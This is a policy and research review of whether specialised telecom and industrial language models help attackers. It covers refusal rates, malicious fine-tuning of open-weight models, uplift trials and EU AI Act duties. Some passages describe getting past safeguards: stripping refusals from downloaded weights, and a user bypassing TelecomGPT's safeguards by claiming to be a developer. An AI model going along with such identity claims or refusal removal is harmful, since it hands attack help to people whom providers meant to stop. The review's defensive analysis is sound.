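A model as able as the best three, scoring 90% on the requests it attempted, would score 31.9% overall if it refused 65% of requests and 17.9% if it refused 80%. The low scores could equally come from models that always try and usually fail. Sabin, Key4biz and Yeni Şafak do not say how Frenos counted refusals, so we can't tell from their accounts which explanation is right.

The reason for a low score matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals. If the best US one scored 5.2% because it refused, removing the refusals might give an attacker a good planner, but if it tried and failed, removing them would help very little. The open-weight models scored far lower than the best commercial ones. Yeni Şafak attributes this gap to differences in safeguards, but weaker safeguards should raise a model's score on this test.

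Other evidence suggests that open-weight models are not far behind in general hacking skill. AISI tested two of them on 70 short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind. These results may be consistent with Frenos's, because a few months' lag can mean a large difference in scores when models improve quickly. Frenos may also have tested weaker open-weight models, or its planning task may demand abilities that short tasks don't.

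A model that succeeds often is more useful to an attacker than one that occasionally finds a working plan. Key4biz explains that Frenos reports both the share of attack routes on which a model succeeded at least once and the share of all attempts that worked. A model that succeeds in 18% of attempts will produce roughly two working plans in ten. Frenos could identify those two with its simulator, but an attacker without an accurate copy of the target would need the expertise to recognise them, or would have to try the plans on the real system, where each failure might raise an alarm.

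Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming results because it sells software that simulates attacks on industrial networks, using a digital copy of the network and an AI agent (Frenos, 2026). Outsiders can't repeat its comparison without knowing which models it tested. The company acknowledges that its study did not show models finding real targets or attacking them without human direction. Its claim that a better set-up could have improved the scores is plausible given the effect of purpose-built tools in CritBench, but Frenos did not test it.

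### No equivalent for communications networks

None of these tests involves a mobile or other public communications network, and Zhou and colleagues name no such test in their review of earlier work. The simulated telecom workplace in the DecodingTrust-Agent Platform mainly concerns customer service. These studies therefore report no score for how far a model could carry an attack on an operator's network.

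The industrial results apply only partly to mobile networks. As in the industrial tests, an agent attacking a mobile network would have to find unfamiliar equipment, learn to communicate with it and change something that matters. But the resulting harm would be lost service rather than a physical state such as an overfull tank. Even a command that the equipment accepts could have little effect, because networks have spare equipment and automatic recovery that may restore service within moments.

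A test on a mobile network could copy the design of PLCBench. Researchers would connect real network software to simulated phones in an isolated laboratory, give an agent limited access and a harmful goal, and record the stages it reached without relying on the agent's own report. The agent would succeed if a set share of the phones lost service and stayed without it while the network's recovery procedures ran. The test should also include engineers who can respond, because mobile operators typically have staff watching their networks around the clock.

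## Does specialisation make a model more useful to an attacker?

Specialisation probably does not make a model much more useful to most attackers. A small telecom model may well help more than the chat model it came from, since it refuses fewer harmful requests and answers more telecom questions correctly. But attackers can also read the manuals or use a much stronger general model, though it refuses more often. The trials that have measured how much language models help people attack computers used only general models, so the evidence about specialised ones is indirect.

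### Willingness times accuracy

A model gives usable help with a request only if it answers and the answer is right:

P(usable help) = P(answer) × P(right | answer).

The figures that Djuhera and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give a rough idea of both factors. Suppose that the share of unsafe answers on TeleHarm is the chance of an answer, and that the share of correct answers to TeleData's test questions is the chance that the answer is right. Training on TeleData then makes the product about six times as large:

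| Version of the model | Chance of an answer | Chance that it is right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.5% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| After telecom training | 22.0% | 47.6% | 10.5% |
| After telecom training and SafeMERGE | 5.2% | 47.3% | 2.5% |
| Original, all refusals removed (hypothetical) | 100% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| After telecom training, all refusals removed (hypothetical) | 100% | 47.6% | 47.6% |

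Most of the sixfold rise comes from weaker refusals. The telecom version is four times as likely to answer and 1.5 times as likely to be right. After SafeMERGE repairs its refusals, it is only about 1.4 times as useful to an attacker as the original.

The last two rows describe an attacker who has the weights and has removed all the refusals, assuming that removing them doesn't affect accuracy. Telecom training happened to weaken refusals, but that doesn't help this attacker, so specialisation makes the model only 1.5 times as useful to them. The weakening matters more when an attacker can only send questions to a model that someone else runs.

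These numbers are only an illustration, because accuracy on exam questions is not the same as accuracy on harmful ones. A model that knows which frequency bands a standard defines might still be very bad at adapting an attack to a particular network. The formula also needs the model's accuracy on the requests it answers, which nobody measured. The two separate percentages are consistent with the telecom model answering anywhere from 0% to 22% of requests correctly, and the original anywhere from 0% to 5.5%. If all the extra answers were wrong, telecom training would not have made the model more useful.

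A real attack also needs more than one right answer. If it needs five, and each has an independent 47.6% chance of being right, the chance of getting all five right is 2.4%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, it is 59%. A stronger general model is therefore more useful for long tasks, provided that it answers. Even for single questions, a general model with 90% accuracy would match the telecom model's 10.5% if it answered only 12% of requests.

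### Classifying threats to 5G networks

The most direct comparison of specialised and general models on a security task is by Pourhanifeh and colleagues, who had models sort six threats to 5G networks into six categories. Each threat could belong to more than one category. They compared three of the Tele-LLMs and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity model from Cisco, with Meta's chat versions of the Llama models that these specialised models were built on.

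The team varied the prompt format, whether the prompt included worked examples, and whether the model always chose its most probable next token or sampled at random. They checked every output by hand. Their main score starts from the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts correct labels, FP wrong labels and FN missed ones. They multiplied this by the share of outputs that were valid, so a model lost points for inventing categories or contradicting itself. The scores without random sampling were:

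| Original model | Field of the adapted version | General, no examples | Adapted, no examples | General, with examples | Adapted, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Telecom | 46.2% | 30.8% | 64.9% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cybersecurity | 53.8% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Telecom | 45.5% | 19.0% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Telecom | 51.6% | 31.3% | 51.3% | 25.0% |

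The adapted version leads in two of the eight comparisons, one of them by less than a point. The other lead depends on the prompt format. The table gives scores in the chat format that Meta intended, which the telecom models lack. When prompted in plain text with examples, the general Llama-3.1 scored 68.8%, the best result in the study.

All the scores are poor. Of the 36 possible labels, 14 were correct, so a program that put every threat in every category would score 28/50, or 56%. Only eight of the 52 configurations scored higher, and none of those used a telecom model. The test therefore shows that these small models are bad at the task with or without specialisation, but not whether telecom training would help a model that could do it.

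The comparison also can't separate the effect of the telecom text from that of the instruction tuning, for which Meta had far more resources than the Tele-LLMs team. Pourhanifeh and colleagues suggest that the general models may already have learned much of the relevant material, and that the task depends more on reasoning about consequences than on knowing the vocabulary. Both are plausible, but less effective instruction tuning could produce the same scores, though the cause doesn't matter to an attacker choosing between two finished models.

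### Training a model for attacks on purpose

A developer of telecom models isn't trying to help attackers, but someone with that aim could choose training data to suit it. OpenAI tested this possibility before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that anyone can alter an open-weight model, so a risk assessment should cover the ways a malicious person could plausibly do so. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for an imagined attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

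Training gpt-oss for cybersecurity achieved very little. Its scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below those of o3, OpenAI's best commercial reasoning model when the tests began. On simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up too soon on promising approaches, which have little to do with cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its scores.

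In biology the same kind of effort brought substantial gains, which Wallace and colleagues attribute mostly to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. They also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, yet after similar treatment the two models did about equally well on biology tests. Extra text on a subject may thus add little once a model has been trained on a good deal of it. But gpt-oss was still trained on a lot of biology text, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of leaving material out altogether.

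OpenAI had an interest in finding the release safe, although it published unflattering details such as the small size of its training set. The cybersecurity training used 264 general hacking puzzles, on subjects such as cryptography and web applications, so the experiment did not test how much a model would gain from knowledge of telecom or industrial equipment. The result is also dated, because general models have since become much better at long tasks. Once poor time management no longer holds models back, a lack of field knowledge could become their next limitation.

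### Is field knowledge scarce?

Some argue that specialisation matters because general training data contains little about infrastructure. The best evidence for this comes from *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026), which tested general models on multiple-choice questions from professional certifications, where the pass mark is usually about 80%. The best models passed the Cisco networking exams, and many passed a test of basic concepts in industrial security. But only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the test on ISA/IEC 62443, the international standard for securing industrial control systems, with 81%. No model scored above 62.4% on questions about configuring one manufacturer's security products.

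This suggests that general models know less about particular products than about principles, and attacks on infrastructure often depend on particular products. But Keppler and colleagues tested no specialised models, so their results don't show whether specialisation would close the gap. ISA/IEC 62443 also mainly covers how to organise protection, which is of limited use to an attacker. The strongest models in the study date from 2025, and its questions came from websites where exam candidates tend to share the ones they found hard.

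Small models can evidently acquire such knowledge. TelecomGPT-R1, for example, beat large commercial models on telecom benchmarks, though by a modest margin. It was right 1.09 times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.14 times as often as GPT-5. A fairly small difference in how often the models refuse would therefore matter more to an attacker than this lead in accuracy.

The opposite view is that general models are already good enough and that tools and live data matter more than further training. In CritBench, purpose-built tools nearly doubled general models' scores on live substation equipment with no further training. In PLCBench, also without further training, more data from the running process helped agents control it.

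General models have also improved quickly. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study of 291 hacking tasks by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research. The length of task that models complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models trail commercial ones by about the same period, so they can handle tasks about half as long. An attacker who wants a capable model without a provider watching could therefore wait six months for a better open-weight general model instead of training a specialised one. Allowing GPT-5.3 Codex to use five times as many tokens also raised the length of task it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

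The strongest general models can also work out things they don't already know about a target. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026), the two Astra models that broke into AISI's simulated network formed hypotheses about its protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. A model that can do this depends less on having memorised the equipment's documentation.

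Criminals' choices mostly fit the second position. CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime* describes a study by Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas of 97,895 threads from underground forums. Many users asked for free access to models sold specifically for crime, such as WormGPT, but the researchers saw very little discussion of whether these models were useful. The developer of one well-known service eventually admitted it was a marketing strategy. tportal's *Kibernetički kriminalci zasad imaju više problema nego koristi pri korištenju AI alata*, a Croatian report on the research, adds that criminals mostly try to use mainstream tools such as Claude and Codex. Many then turn to older open-weight models, which refuse less but are weaker and often need more computing power.

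Many forum users evidently accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer refusals, which is the trade-off in the product formula. A specialised model that refused little and knew a lot might appeal to them. But these users discuss spam and fraud, so their preferences are a poor guide to what a state-backed group planning to disable a mobile network would want.

More evidence supports the second position, especially for attackers who can run an agent. It is weakest for material that no general model has seen and no search engine can find, such as an operator's network plans and internal fault reports. A model trained on these documents could provide details that a stronger general model couldn't. Even then, it would mainly help an attacker who had obtained the model but not the documents.

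### What trials with people have found

Measuring how much a model helps a person takes a trial in which some people have the model and others don't. The model's test scores don't show this, because a person may ask the wrong questions or fail to notice a wrong answer.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early study of this kind, which Meta ran with 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and Llama 3 405B. Because participants always used the model in the second hour, practice could explain any improvement, and tiredness or a harder challenge could explain any decline.

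Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing half of their 157 participants to have access to general models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. AISI commissioned the trial from RAND, the research organisation where most of them work. The completion rate for the easiest of three simulated attacks was 18 percentage points higher among novices with a model than among novices without one, and the difference among technical participants was 5 points. Most of the estimated effects of having a model were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks.

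The trial also gives an idea of how much refusals hinder an attacker. Refusals slowed people down, but a single refusal often did not stop them. Half of the people with access to a model met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

These results were out of date within a month. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent program, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. People advised by older chatbots had failed at these challenges, but the agent, working by itself, solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions it was given were simple and required no knowledge of cybersecurity. The retest doesn't give a new figure for uplift, because the targets had known weaknesses and no active defenders, and there was no human comparison group.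 But it suggests that a small telecom chatbot would be a poor choice for a novice who can install an agent.

### A trial of a specialised model

A biology trial would be a good template for the missing experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and general language models. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial mainly measured the quality of their help rather than how often they refused to give it.

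Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is no sign of uplift, but so few people succeeded that the result is compatible with a success rate with models anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Partial progress was more informative. People with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of those without.

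The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, where field-specific accuracy mattered. Hong and colleagues note that newer models for biology make fewer such errors. A telecom trial should likewise include tasks that depend on exact details of the equipment, since a specialised model is most likely to help with those.

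Participants would work on a simulated mobile network, isolated from the internet and from any real operator, while software recorded each step they completed. For industrial equipment, AISI already has a simulated control system that researchers could adapt. Everyone would have manuals, public standards and an offline collection of web pages. One group would have nothing else, a second would also have the telecom model, and a third would instead have the strongest general model that an attacker could realistically obtain. The difference in performance between the second and third groups would be the operational uplift from specialisation. If the third group did better, there would be no such uplift, even if the second group clearly outperformed the first.

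To find out why the telecom model helped, researchers would need to test both it and the chat model it was built from, each with and without refusals. Comparing these four versions would separate the two factors in the product formula. Participants could use them all through the same chat window without knowing which one they had, which was impossible in the biology trial.

The main obstacle is the number of people. To detect a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

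n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

participants. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise from 10% to 20%,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196,

or about 200 people in each group. Three groups would need about 600, roughly four times as many as took part in the biology trial. With 75 in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a rise from 10% to about 27%.

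Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group because they expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks proved much harder. At the 6.6% success rate they observed without models, detecting even a doubling would take about 317 people per group. A small pilot would help researchers choose tasks that novices sometimes complete, and counting the steps each person finishes would provide more information than recording only pass or fail.

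Smaller effects are impractical to detect. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 12% would take more than 3,800 people per group, although two extra successes in every hundred attempts could matter a great deal if the target were a national network. Researchers who found no significant difference would therefore have to report how large an uplift their trial could rule out.

The answer would also change over time, as the RAND results did. An open-weight telecom model stays the same after release, while the general models an attacker could use instead keep improving. Any uplift from the specialised model will therefore probably shrink, unless its developers keep training newer models on the same material.

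## Who must make a specialised model safe?

The company that fine-tunes a model can best preserve its refusals, and the operator that connects it to a network can best limit the damage if those refusals fail. With few exceptions, EU law does not require either of them to check whether a specialised model still refuses to help with attacks. Whether anyone checks depends mostly on licences, customers and voluntary guidance.

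### What each party controls

Several organisations usually handle a specialised model. A company such as Meta or Alibaba releases a general model, a university or vendor fine-tunes it, a website or cloud company hosts the result, and an operator uses it.

| Party | What it controls | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Release of the weights, the first safety training, the licence | Recall the weights once people have downloaded them |
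| Fine-tuner | Training data, including refusals, and tests before and after training | Stop a later user from removing the refusals |
| Host | Identity checks, filters and logs on its own service | See what people do with downloaded copies |
| Operator | Staff permissions, private documents, links to live equipment | Affect how outsiders use the same model |

A website that only offers a model for download can take it down or ask users to log in, but a company that runs the model on its own servers can also screen questions and answers, keep records and close accounts. If a model wrongly answers 5% of harmful requests and a filter misses 20% of harmful answers, 1% of harmful requests get a harmful answer, provided that the two fail independently. But a person with the weights can run the model without the filter.

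The operator's most important choice is whether the model can change anything. A model that can only read fault logs can still give an intruder useful advice, but it can't switch off a mast. Bose and Adyapak recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible, checking each action before an agent can trigger a tool, and recording which agent caused which action so that staff can trace a chain of misuse. These controls take staff and money, and Bose and Adyapak observe that smaller telecom companies tend to rely on other companies' models with limited governance.

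### When does a fine-tuner become a provider?

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for a general-purpose model fall on its provider, the organisation that develops it and places it on the EU market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

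A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the update takes about four more. Fine-tuning all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, roughly the size of the academic telecom collections, therefore takes

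6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 10²⁰ operations.

Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ floating-point operations. The fine-tuning uses 0.013% of that compute, and the developer would need to train on 5 trillion tokens of telecom text to use a third of it.

Changes far below the threshold can weaken refusals. In tests by Djuhera and colleagues, five passes through 80 telecom examples were enough to weaken those of Llama-3.1-8B. If each example had 500 tokens, the training took about 10¹⁶ operations. The threshold for that model is about 25 million times higher.

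OTel 2.0 is a less clear case because its developers used so much text. Training all the weights of a 31-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10²² operations. That is less than a third of the compute used to train the original Gemma 4 model if Google trained it on more than 1.2 trillion tokens, which is very likely, since Meta used about 15 trillion for a much smaller model. But if modifiers can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the Commission applies a fallback threshold. Unless the original counts as a model with systemic risk, this threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3 × 10²², which OTel 2.0 would exceed. Whether OTel 2.0 exceeds the threshold could therefore depend on what its developers know about Gemma, though in practice a rough estimate should be enough to keep them below it.

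### Is the threshold a gap or a sensible limit?

Most fine-tuners would not have to test their model's refusals even if they crossed the threshold. An ordinary provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission limits a fine-tuner's duties to the modification itself. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can also be exempt from the documentation duty.

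The Act requires providers to test a model against attackers and reduce its risks only if the model poses systemic risk. It presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can also designate smaller models. An 8-billion-parameter model would have to train on more than 200 trillion tokens to reach that figure. A university could therefore publish a telecom model that answers half of all harmful requests and still meet its duties as a provider under the Act.

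There are good reasons not to treat every fine-tuner as a provider. The compute used is easy to estimate, but OTel alone started as a family of 30 models, each of which would need its own paperwork. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. It also argues that an original developer can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including fine-tuning that removes refusals and takes little compute. OpenAI did so when it trained a version of gpt-oss for misuse before releasing the model. For models below 10²⁵ operations, though, the original developer has no such duty either.

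The Commission calls the one-third figure "indicative", and its underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It could therefore in principle decide that someone who removed the refusals from a very powerful model had changed its systemic risk, however little computing that took. The Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible, because it describes the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider. Neither text is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

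The threshold is a sensible way to decide who has to write documentation, but it is almost useless for deciding who should check refusals. Lowering it would not help much, because any figure low enough to cover training on 80 examples would cover almost every student project, and the fine-tuners it covered would still only have to write documentation, not run tests. A better rule would depend on how the model behaves. It could require anyone who publishes a model for an infrastructure field to run the same harmful and legitimate requests through the original and specialised versions and report both results. Grading 2,500 answers by hand takes about two weeks of full-time work, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for the developers of a model with millions of downloads.

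### The duties from December 2027

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that contain a model. It classes some systems as high-risk, including those intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Their providers must manage risks, ensure that the systems keep logs, allow for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027. The duties will not apply to systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

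Most telecom assistants will probably fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as summarised in the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system is high-risk on this ground only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and its user is an organisation that the state has designated as critical. Systems that handle trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load don't qualify, and neither do tools used only for cybersecurity. The draft's example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure is one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. In electricity, a system that watches for anomalies in grid stability or shutdown procedures would be high-risk.

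The final law, which Parliament and Council adopted in July, may be broader than the draft guidelines. Under its new definition, a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. For example, an agent that adjusts a live mobile network to save energy is meant for optimisation, which the draft guidelines exclude, but a bad adjustment could cut off emergency calls. The agent's operator would therefore be unwise to rely on the examples in the draft.

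Even where these duties apply, they mainly protect an operator from its own AI system. A provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which could include a dishonest employee asking the system how to damage the operator's plant. But this part of the Act does not cover a stranger who downloads a similar model and uses it to attack the plant.

The rules on responsibility also give providers a reason to issue disclaimers. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Under the 2026 regulation, the earlier provider must then hand over documentation, explain known failures and give technical access, unless it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

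Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes a second reason for vendors to add such a statement. The draft guidelines treat a vendor as offering a high-risk system if it presents the system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. If the vendor does exclude them, a small water company that ignores the exclusion could take on a provider's duties with no right to the vendor's help.

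The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model inside it. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. This requirement seems hard to meet for a model that thousands of companies download without contacting its developer. Fine-tuners also need to know whether retraining a system counts as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that in June the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this and on responsibility along the supply chain.

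### Licences, usage policies and risk thresholds

A developer can also set conditions through its licence. Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1 prohibits using the model to create malicious code. It also prohibits using the model to operate critical infrastructure, which it lists among the uses that risk death or injury. Read literally, the second ban could apply to a telecom company that lets a fine-tuned Llama manage its network, the sort of use telecom models are meant for. Alibaba released Qwen-2-7B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such restrictions.

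Providers of hosted models distinguish more clearly between attacking infrastructure and running it. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits helping to disrupt power grids, water treatment plants or telecommunications networks. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bans malicious hacking and also prohibits automating high-stakes decisions about critical infrastructure without human review. These companies can detect violations and close accounts. A licence for downloaded weights gives the model's owner grounds to sue, but the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter someone planning to break into a power company.

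The Commission allows some safety conditions in licences that count as free and open-source. A developer may verify who downloads a model and restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. But people who receive the model must be free to pass it on, so a verified user could legally share it with people who haven't been verified, and download checks therefore delay the model's spread more than they prevent it.

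The largest developers also publish frameworks that define when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two cyber levels. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI defines the severe harm it wants to prevent as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta's framework of February 2025 sets its main cyber threshold at the automated takeover of a company network protected according to best practice.

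None of these thresholds measures knowledge of telecom or industrial equipment, and a small telecom model would fall far below them all. That may be appropriate, because such a model adds so little to what attackers can already get. But the frameworks do little to show what happens when someone else fine-tunes an open-weight model that was just below a threshold at release. The developer has to test for this before release, because it can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

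### What the industry and governments ask for

The telecom industry's advice concentrates on reliability. In *Cybersecurity Awareness Month*, published by the GSMA, Bariah recommends that models check claims against trusted databases, that filters or human reviewers step in when a prompt looks like an attempt to override the rules, and that companies regularly test the models they have deployed. In her exercise with TelecomGPT, a user could get past the model's safeguards by claiming to be a developer, which shows why identity checks belong outside the model. Her recommendations don't include testing whether a model helps with attacks on networks.

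Government agencies have focused on how AI systems connect to industrial equipment. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published joint principles for AI in operational technology. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions, to avoid using language models for safety decisions, and to send data out of the industrial network for analysis instead of giving an AI system access to the network. Following this advice limits the harm from a manipulated or mistaken model. It offers less protection against an intruder who uses their own model, although a network with fewer entry points is harder for any attacker to break into.

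### Stronger models for approved defenders

Several 2026 programmes try to help defenders without giving attackers the same help. Anthropic and OpenAI each verify security professionals so that their models refuse fewer of these users' requests for defensive work. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected technology companies and maintainers of important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. The first partners were mostly large firms such as Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. When they fix a flaw in widely used software, they also protect any water company that runs the software and installs the update.

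That last step is often the difficult one. Sabin reports that many infrastructure operators are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt services that people depend on. If a utility with one computer specialist can safely repair only five flaws a year, it gains little from a model that finds 200. Some newer initiatives address resources instead of access. Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, have started a foundation to strengthen the defences of US utilities, and Sabin says that the White House and AI companies have begun their own efforts.

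Approved access also has to run through the provider's servers, so an operator may have to send out details of its network. Intruders can steal an approved account, although the provider can watch for unusual use and close the account. These programmes work well for a large operator that already trusts a cloud provider, but poorly for an operator whose rules require network data to stay on its own machines.

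### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open telecom models can cite this need for local control, and emergencies like the one at Hugging Face, when a commercial model refused to help investigate a break-in. Openness also helps people find and fix safety problems. Djuhera and colleagues could measure the loss of refusals and repair it only because the models were public.

The main argument for restricting release is that it can't be undone. A developer who discovers a problem in a hosted model can correct it for everyone the same day, but copies of an open model stay as they are, and nobody can monitor their use. People who favour restriction can also argue that today's small models are a poor guide to the risk. Sabin writes that it is only a matter of time before freely available models make attacks on industrial systems easier, and open-weight models have recently trailed the best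 commercial ones by only a few months. A telecom company that fine-tunes an open-weight model two years from now will start from something far more capable than Llama-3.1-8B.

Much of the disagreement is about what a restriction would keep from attackers. Withholding a model trained only on public standards and papers denies them very little, since they can train a similar one or give the documents to a general model. But it deprives smaller operators of a tool they can run themselves. For these models, the better policy is open release with refusals in the training data and published test results.

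The weights of a model trained on an operator's configurations, fault reports and network plans may contain details that an attacker could not get elsewhere. The operator should therefore keep the model on its own machines and guard it as carefully as those documents.

The argument for releasing models trained on public material also depends on how capable the underlying general model is. If its developer has found that it can carry out serious attacks once its refusals are removed, the developer should decide whether to release it before any telecom company trains it further.
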